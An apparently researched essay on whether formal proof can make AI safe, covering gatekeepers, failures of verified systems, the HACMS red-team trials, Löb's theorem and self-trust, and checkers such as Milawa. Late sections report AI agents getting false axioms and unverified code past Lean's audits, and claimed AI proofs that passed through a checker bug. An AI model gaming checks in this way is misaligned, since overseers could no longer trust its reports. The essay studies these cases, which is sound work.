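Some people make the more sweeping claim that computability theory rules out safe AI. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, addresses popular accounts of a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It observes that if these accounts were right, researchers would have to abandon formal verification as well as AI safety. Like the similar theorem about gatekeepers, the impossibility result rules out a method that would work for every possible program. A developer needs to verify only one program and can design it to be easier to verify, as Omohundro emphasises. Finding a good model and specification is still difficult in practice.

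### Whether anyone would accept the restrictions

Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and in which small differences do not quickly grow into large ones. Her examples include electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite these closed fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and Ammann gave no figure in her reply.

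According to Hatfield-Dodds, restricting AI to verified tools would also be uncompetitive, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks. It would be unstable too, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro thinks that AI systems confined to formally specified problems could do the same work, but he worries that even models small enough to run on a phone could cause harm. A gatekeeper doesn't protect anyone from a model that someone else runs without one, which is partly why ARIA changed course.

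Ammann's better argument is that many narrow applications could add up. Verified software and better-protected power and water systems would reduce the damage that any attacker could do, including an AI system that nobody controls. This approach doesn't require every AI developer to accept a gatekeeper.

She also hopes that rivals could use proofs to check each other's promises. Dickson replies that someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann would combine the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This might work, but the parties would then have to trust the hardware, and some may need to inspect it.

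### Where verified systems have failed

The record of verified software shows where proofs tend to fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and disturbed its network and disk operations, for example by duplicating messages. They found 16 bugs:

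| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A line break inside a request made the server carry out extra commands |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a tool reported that the program had passed |

Many of these bugs were serious. Verdi erased the old saved copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers had known that their specification left out this protection and did not consider the omission a bug. The disagreement shows that users may expect a property that the developers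 never meant to prove.

The proofs were nevertheless effective where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their central protocols. Bug reports for four mature, unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs from a single year. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. A verified component can violate a property its developers set out to prove only if it contains a mistake that the specification or verifier also misses.

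IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its connecting code, so extending proofs to more of a system may help. Testing also helps. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests focused on the boundaries of the verified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the bugs they missed was a crash in Verdi when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The program that crashed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

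Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports that programmers still make mistakes when they turn the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, into working code. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though Fonseca and colleagues' independent work supports it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a compiler study that found the same pattern. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, the verified compiler, but only in a part without a proof and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no case in which CompCert's verified part produced wrong code.

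These results partly support both sides. Proof greatly reduced errors in the parts it covered, and the remaining errors were mostly in assumptions about what lay outside those parts. The distributed systems had a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, which people could test thoroughly. An AI system that acts in the world would require assumptions about traffic, patients or an economy, where much more could go wrong.

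### An attack outside the proved model

Attackers can sometimes succeed without violating anything in a proof. In 2005 researchers proved important security properties of the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. They showed that the device and the network confirm each other's identity and agree on a key that stays secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that left both properties intact:

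1. The network sends the third of the handshake's four messages. The device installs the agreed key and starts a counter that should never repeat a value with that key.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the network sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The device now encrypts new data with the same key and counter values as before. By comparing the two sets of encrypted data, the attacker can often work out what they say.

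The attacker never learns the key. The proof did not specify when a device should install the key, so it could not rule out a device installing the key twice. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

A better model could have included this step, and later researchers extended their models of the protocol. The attack is therefore evidence against treating a proof as final, but not against using one. The attack is worrying for more ambitious proposals because the handshake has only four messages and experts had studied it for more than a decade.

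### The HACMS trials

The best evidence that proofs can protect a physical machine comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, a full-sized Boeing helicopter and several ground vehicles. A red team of professional attackers then tried to break in. They knew the complete design and source code but could attack only remotely, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

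The red team first had six weeks of access to the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could take over the quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator's commands, crashing the operator's computer, and then sending new commands.

In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved that the software could not misuse memory in the ways many attacks exploit, that it would reject any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motors. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

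In the second phase, a harder test, the seL4 kernel divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One contained the verified software for communicating with the operator, and the other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera program. The researchers gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera program, once while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter used a similar arrangement, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

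DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try to take over the quadcopter. The programme manager told Air Force Magazine that no one succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the red team's work, because nobody knows how hard the visitors tried.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more mixed. *The Fracture Project* credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained. The attackers could make an aircraft leave its permitted area because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. The vehicles' communications also had weaknesses, and the programme had decided not to cover much of that area.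 In other cases, people who were not experts in the verification tools could believe they had stronger guarantees than they did.

The comparison with the original vehicles also exaggerates the effect of proof, because the researchers added authentication, which the original quadcopter lacked, and changed its processor and operating system. A careful conventional redesign might have stopped some of the same attacks, but the programme did not test one. The second phase gives better evidence for proof itself, because the attackers started inside the computer and had to get past seL4's verified separation to reach the critical software.

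This is strong evidence that proofs about software can protect things in the world. It also suggests that a verified barrier need not make a machine too slow to use. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message, about 10 per cent more than the 206 an unverified rival took. But the barrier only had to separate programs, which is much easier than deciding which of an AI system's actions are harmful. If an AI system in the Linux compartment had been responsible for spotting obstacles, seL4 would not have stopped it from sending the flight software false information through a permitted channel.

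The braking failure is more relevant to world models. A vehicle's deceleration involves simple physics that engineers can measure, yet the designers still got it wrong. This supports Dickson's doubts about more complicated models, although a monitor that compared predicted and actual braking might have caught the error. Neither HACMS nor the distributed systems were a test of whether people can specify harm to society, or whether a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI would be as hard to build as the AI itself.

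### Results that could change the argument

Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it might lose him his bet. A convincing one would put an unverified AI controller behind a gatekeeper in a real power grid or fleet of vehicles. Its designers would publish the model, the specification and the bound on harm beforehand. Independent attackers would look for harmful actions that the gatekeeper allowed, and the operators would record how many useful actions it blocked. Critics should become less sceptical if accidents stayed within the bound and the system worked at least as well as conventional alternatives.

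Supporters should lower their expectations if harmful events repeatedly fell outside the model without triggering the monitor, or if designers could make the model sound only by making it so cautious that the backup controller ran the system most of the time. Either result would be especially damaging to their case if it occurred in a grid or a fleet of vehicles, because supporters consider these fields the most suitable.

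Such a trial is practical only for fairly modest bounds. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once per million hours would require a thousand vehicles to run day and night for 125 days without an accident. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for an engineered pandemic. For such risks, people would have to judge the world model by its science and by how well similar models had done on smaller problems.

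## Why proof lasted in some lines of work and not in others

People still use proof to check software, and they still publish theorems about programs that read each other's code. But hardly anyone now tries to show by proof that an agent can trust its successor. There are at least five plausible explanations:

- An outside checker does not have to prove its own soundness, so it never meets the Löbian obstacle.
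- Löb's theorem helps programs cooperate but stops an agent from trusting its own proofs in general.
- Questions about cooperation have definite answers, while researchers never agreed on what would count as solving self-trust.
- Deep learning produced capable systems that do not decide by searching for proofs.
- Verification had software, money and institutions behind it.

All five contain some truth, but none of them fits every case alone.

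### Who has to establish soundness

Verified software never ran into the Löbian obstacle because people who use Lean decide for themselves whether to trust it, while a tiling agent had to prove something close to soundness about its successor.

Open-source game theory is harder to explain in this way because the agents themselves use logic. FairBot searches for a proof before it acts, and that proof may be about a program that is searching for a proof about FairBot. Yet researchers were still determining the outcomes of matches between such programs in 2026.

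A better explanation is who has to establish that the logic is sound, regardless of where the logic is. FairBot acts on proofs but never has to prove that proofs are reliable. Its designers assume that they are, and Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that their proof system is sound. The nine matches they could not settle support this explanation, because a program in them may need a short proof that the system's own short proofs are consistent. The theory therefore gets stuck roughly where its programs have to establish something about the reliability of their own logic.

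The Löbian obstacle alone does not explain why work on self-trust declined when it did. By 2014 logicians had two constructions that avoided both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and researchers could have built on these if the obstacle had been the only difficulty.

### Löb's theorem as help and hindrance

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, their code makes true the one conditional that Löb's theorem needs, which is that they cooperate if their cooperation is provable. Trusting a successor's proofs requires a similar conditional for every action the successor might prove safe, which is that the action is safe if the successor proves it so, and no code makes all of these conditionals true.

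In slides on reflective reasoning, Kumar (2017) nevertheless treated trust in successors and trust in peers as one problem. In both cases, an AI system may have to rely on a more powerful agent that it can reason about only abstractly. FairBot's task is easier because it has its opponent's complete code and needs to prove only one fact about it.

Löb's theorem does not always lead to cooperation, however. It also makes two CupodBots defect, and it lets a chain of agents trust each other if they search for proofs in the right order. The theorem explains why the two fields got different results, but unwelcome results can sustain a field as well as welcome ones. The theorem also has little to do with why verified software flourished.

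### Questions with agreed answers

Two given programs either cooperate or do not, and anyone can recognise a proof of the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell could therefore publish ten open problems in 2022, and another group could solve some of them in 2026.

Research on self-trust began with a similar goal, to design an agent that could approve its successors without procrastinating forever. Work declined soon after people met it. *Vingean Reflection* describes the remaining dissatisfaction as "insufficiently articulated", and people did not even agree that a good agent should pass all the harder tests.

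Within the fields that survived, work also progressed further where its goal was clearly defined. Researchers kept working out matches between programs, but the search for the best modal agent stalled because nobody could say precisely what "best" should mean. Verification has done well with cryptographic code, where published standards define what the code should do. It has made much less progress with AI systems that act in the world, where there is no agreed test for whether a specification covers every serious harm.

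A clear target is not enough for proof to last in a line of work, though. Schmidhuber's target theorem states exactly what a Gödel machine must prove before it rewrites itself, but no one has yet built a practical one.

### Deep learning and money

Deep learning was probably not the original reason researchers looked beyond proof. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares were already calling formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Christiano had proposed a probabilistic alternative a year earlier, and logical induction, which followed in 2016, does not use neural networks. These researchers had a more basic reason, which was that an agent needs beliefs about statements it cannot yet prove.

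Deep learning better explains why few people came back to proof-based research. Once the most capable systems were neural networks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had shown that agents could improve by testing, a theory of agents that wait for proofs didn't describe anything people were building.

Learning had the opposite effect on proof used as a check. In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) compare OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts with its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that in both cases a statistical model proposed candidates and a mechanical test determined whether each one succeeded. Better models therefore made proof checkers more useful.

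They also prove that some limits remain however good the model is. Suppose a program can check any proposed solution to a problem, but no algorithm can always tell whether a problem has a solution. If a model makes at most some number of attempts at each problem, where a program can compute that number, and then answers "no solution", it will be wrong about infinitely many problems. In security, the "solution" is an exploit, an input that makes a program misbehave. A model's failure to find an exploit therefore does not show that none exists, and only a proof can.

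Open-source game theory survived even though neural networks do not search for proofs about each other, so deep learning does not fully explain why other proof-based work faded. The field may have lasted because its programs can also represent contracts, institutions or code that an AI system writes.

Verification clearly received more funding than reflection, but reflection received some. According to its *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $36,750 for Kumar's work on reflection. ARIA committed more than a thousand times as much to Safeguarded AI. But most of the main results in open-source game theory came from a few researchers at a time, without a programme on that scale. Funding therefore explains a field's size better than its survival. It is also partly a result of success, because companies pay for verification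 when they have seen it work.

### A combination that fits the cases

Proof worked best where no agent or program had to prove its own formal system sound and where people agreed beforehand on what a proof would have to establish. This is an inference from comparing the cases, and none of the researchers discussed here puts it this way.

| Line of work | Must something prove its own system sound? | Is there an agreed goal for the proof? | Outcome |
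|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Yes | Only until about 2014 | Little new work by proof |
| Gödel machine | Yes | Yes | No practical version |
| Matches between programs | Mostly no | Yes | Small but active |
| Search for the best modal agent | Mostly no | No | Stalled |
| Verified software | No | Yes | Growing quickly |
| Gatekeepers for AI acting in the world | No | Only for narrow tasks | Few results so far |

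Six cases judged with hindsight are weak evidence, and some of them have other explanations. The length of the search and the lack of suitable axioms would probably have stopped the Gödel machine even without the Löbian obstacle. A shortage of reliable world models has also held back gatekeepers. Nor do the two conditions explain why verified software has grown so much faster than open-source game theory. That difference also depends on funding and on AI systems that have made proofs easier to produce.

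### How Milawa replaces its own checker

The first condition may not hold forever, because proof checkers are programs, and people tend to replace programs with better versions. If the current checker has to verify its replacement, a formal system must once again reason about its own proofs.

The theorem prover Milawa shows that this can work. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain, its kernel has 1,700 lines of code in the programming language Lisp and starts with a simple proof checker. Call this checker A. A user can replace it as follows:

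1. The user defines a new checker B as a function in Milawa's own logic.
2. The user proves a "fidelity claim": whenever B accepts a proof of some formula φ, there is also a proof of φ that A would accept.
3. A checks the proof of this claim, and the kernel then switches to B.
4. To install a third checker C, the user must prove the same claim about C and A, but can now write the proof in the form that B accepts.

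B has the advantage of allowing larger steps. For example, "Q or P" obviously follows from "P or Q", but A accepts this only if the proof brings in an axiom and then applies another rule. B can accept it in one step because the user has proved once and for all that the longer version exists.

Milawa's second checker adds 26 rules of this kind. Davis and Myreen had worried that proving its fidelity claim would be impractical, and the proof involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Later checkers were easier to justify because each could use the shortcuts in the one before. The eleventh and last can carry out sequences of Milawa's automatic proof methods as a single step.

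Davis and Myreen compared the checkers on one moderately difficult theorem. They failed to construct a proof for checker A, even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took nearly nine hours to check its version of the proof, and the eleventh took less than three minutes.

Löb's theorem does not prevent any of this, because the fidelity claim is not a claim that φ is true. However, later checkers can prove only what A could already prove in principle, so they shorten Milawa's proofs without strengthening its logic.

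Users still need a reason to believe that what A proves is true. Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel implements this logic correctly, and that their own Lisp system runs the kernel correctly on a model of an x86 processor. The result holds no matter how anyone uses the command for replacing the checker. Anyone who relies on this result has to trust HOL4 and the processor model instead.

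An agent cannot use Milawa's method alone to trust a successor. It could establish that every action the successor takes has a proof of safety, but Löb's theorem still prevents it from concluding that those actions are safe.

### What Fallenstein and Kumar built in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, worked on this missing step. One of their examples is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the replacement mechanism never changes, people can verify it once. If an update may also change the mechanism, the system has to be able to take a proof that the new version is safe and conclude from it that the new version is safe. The new version must then be able to do the same for its successor.

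HOL stands for higher-order logic, which several theorem provers use. Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a copy of this logic, "inner HOL", defined within the HOL4 prover, or "outer HOL". Their argument has three steps:

1. Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, that is, in every structure that satisfies its axioms. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved this.
2. For a given statement φ, the software constructs a model in which φ means the same as it does in outer HOL.
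3. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model, and therefore in outer HOL too.

The second step needs the extra assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that it yields a model of set theory, and the standard axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. Outer HOL is therefore stronger than inner HOL, as Gödel's second theorem requires. But inner HOL cannot include the same assumption for a further copy inside itself, so the argument works only once.

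To make it repeatable, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism, a later name for the construction in the tiling draft that used the unspecified number κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system demands a proof of the following:

> For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

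In outer HOL, the existence of this proof implies that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 such cardinals. This assumes one more cardinal than before, but installing v also used up one of the t + 1 updates that the original system had to survive, so the two changes cancel out. The new version can then use the same argument.

Guaranteeing safety for any number of updates requires assuming that there are arbitrarily long finite sequences of these cardinals, and few engineers would expect a proof about overwriting a file to need such an assumption. The sequences would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an even stronger assumption that set theorists often study.

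Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of these principles but left a working self-modifying system for later. They planned to build toy agents in HOL next. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein gives the project a practical motive, which is that researchers who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important difficulty was indeed one the theory had not made obvious. It came from HOL's type variables, which let one definition apply to many kinds of object.

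They also suggested an extensible version of HOL as an alternative to Milawa. Milawa requires a new checker to accept only statements that the original could prove. An extensible HOL could accept any checker it could prove sound, even one that could prove more. The logic could then grow stronger, but each increase in strength would have to come out of the large-cardinal assumptions made at the start.

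### Verifying the checkers in use today

Current projects mostly avoid self-trust, either by verifying a checker in a separate system or by proving something weaker than soundness. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* takes the first approach. CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, and its developers have used the HOL4 theorem prover to prove checkers correct down to their machine code. Users still have to trust HOL4's logic and kernel, the computer that runs HOL4, and the formal model of the machine that runs the checker.

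Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a second complete checker for Lean in Lean itself, so its properties can also be proved in Lean. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro took first steps towards proving that the checker follows an abstract description of Lean's logic, and hopes to use such proofs to justify future changes to the kernel. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out a proof that the checker follows the rules of that logic, but proving in Lean that the rules are consistent would require an additional assumption.

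There is now more reason to do this work, because AI systems are good at finding gaps in the software around a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to a bug in how Lean handled the "apply?" command. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. The Lean community has also released comparator, a tool that checks proofs against a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky shortcuts such as native_decide.

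*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, gives more alarming examples from what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". AI agents got false axioms and unverified code past Lean's auditing commands. Lean even marked as verified an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers.

The polemic concludes that checking the checker never ends, because Lean's kernel depends on a compiler, the compiler on an operating system, and so on. Davis and Myreen partly answer this by verifying the Lisp system that compiles and runs Milawa, which leaves only a small unverified program to connect it to the operating system. The polemic also argues that most flaws will go undetected because there are so many proofs. That does not follow, since independent checkers can recheck every proof automatically,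 though the checkers might share a flaw.

### When AI systems extend the tools

ARIA wants its verification toolkit to be "extensible by AI systems themselves". This could bring back the Löbian obstacle, depending on what the AI systems change.

Most extensions should not harm the logic. An AI system could add a better way of searching for proofs or a library of useful theorems, and the existing kernel would still check every result. It could also write a faster checker, as long as it supplied a proof, like Milawa's, that the new checker accepts only theorems already provable in the existing kernel. The size of those proofs was a serious problem for Davis and Myreen, but it matters much less now that agents can write millions of lines. Milawa's method may therefore be more useful today than it was in 2015.

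A proof of Milawa's kind cannot justify a new axiom that lets the system prove something it could not prove before. For a proof to give real assurance, Kang and Kim require that the formal system be consistent and that it be chosen before the statement to be proved. An AI system that could choose its axioms afterwards could "prove" any program safe by adding the program's safety as an axiom. Every new kind of hardware may need axioms like those that Ho and colleagues wrote for processor instructions, so the temptation to add axioms can arise without exotic set theory.

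*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting a system change even the rules for approving changes. A language model or a person submits a modification with a proof, and a gate admits the modification if an independent kernel accepts the proof. The demonstration modifies an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One change makes the interpreter treat a number at the front of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate admits this change because existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

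The gate's own criteria can change too, but only if another gate one level up approves the change. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question. Adding levels does not remove the need for trust from outside, because people must still either keep the top gate fixed or decide for themselves when to change it.

The division between outside checks and self-trust therefore holds only while people choose the foundations. Choosing them will be harder if AI systems propose new definitions and axioms faster than anyone can read them. People might then ask another AI system which ones to accept, and that system would need grounds for trusting reasoning it could not fully reproduce. MIRI's researchers faced a similar problem in 2013, although an AI system today would probably address it with probabilities instead of a proof.
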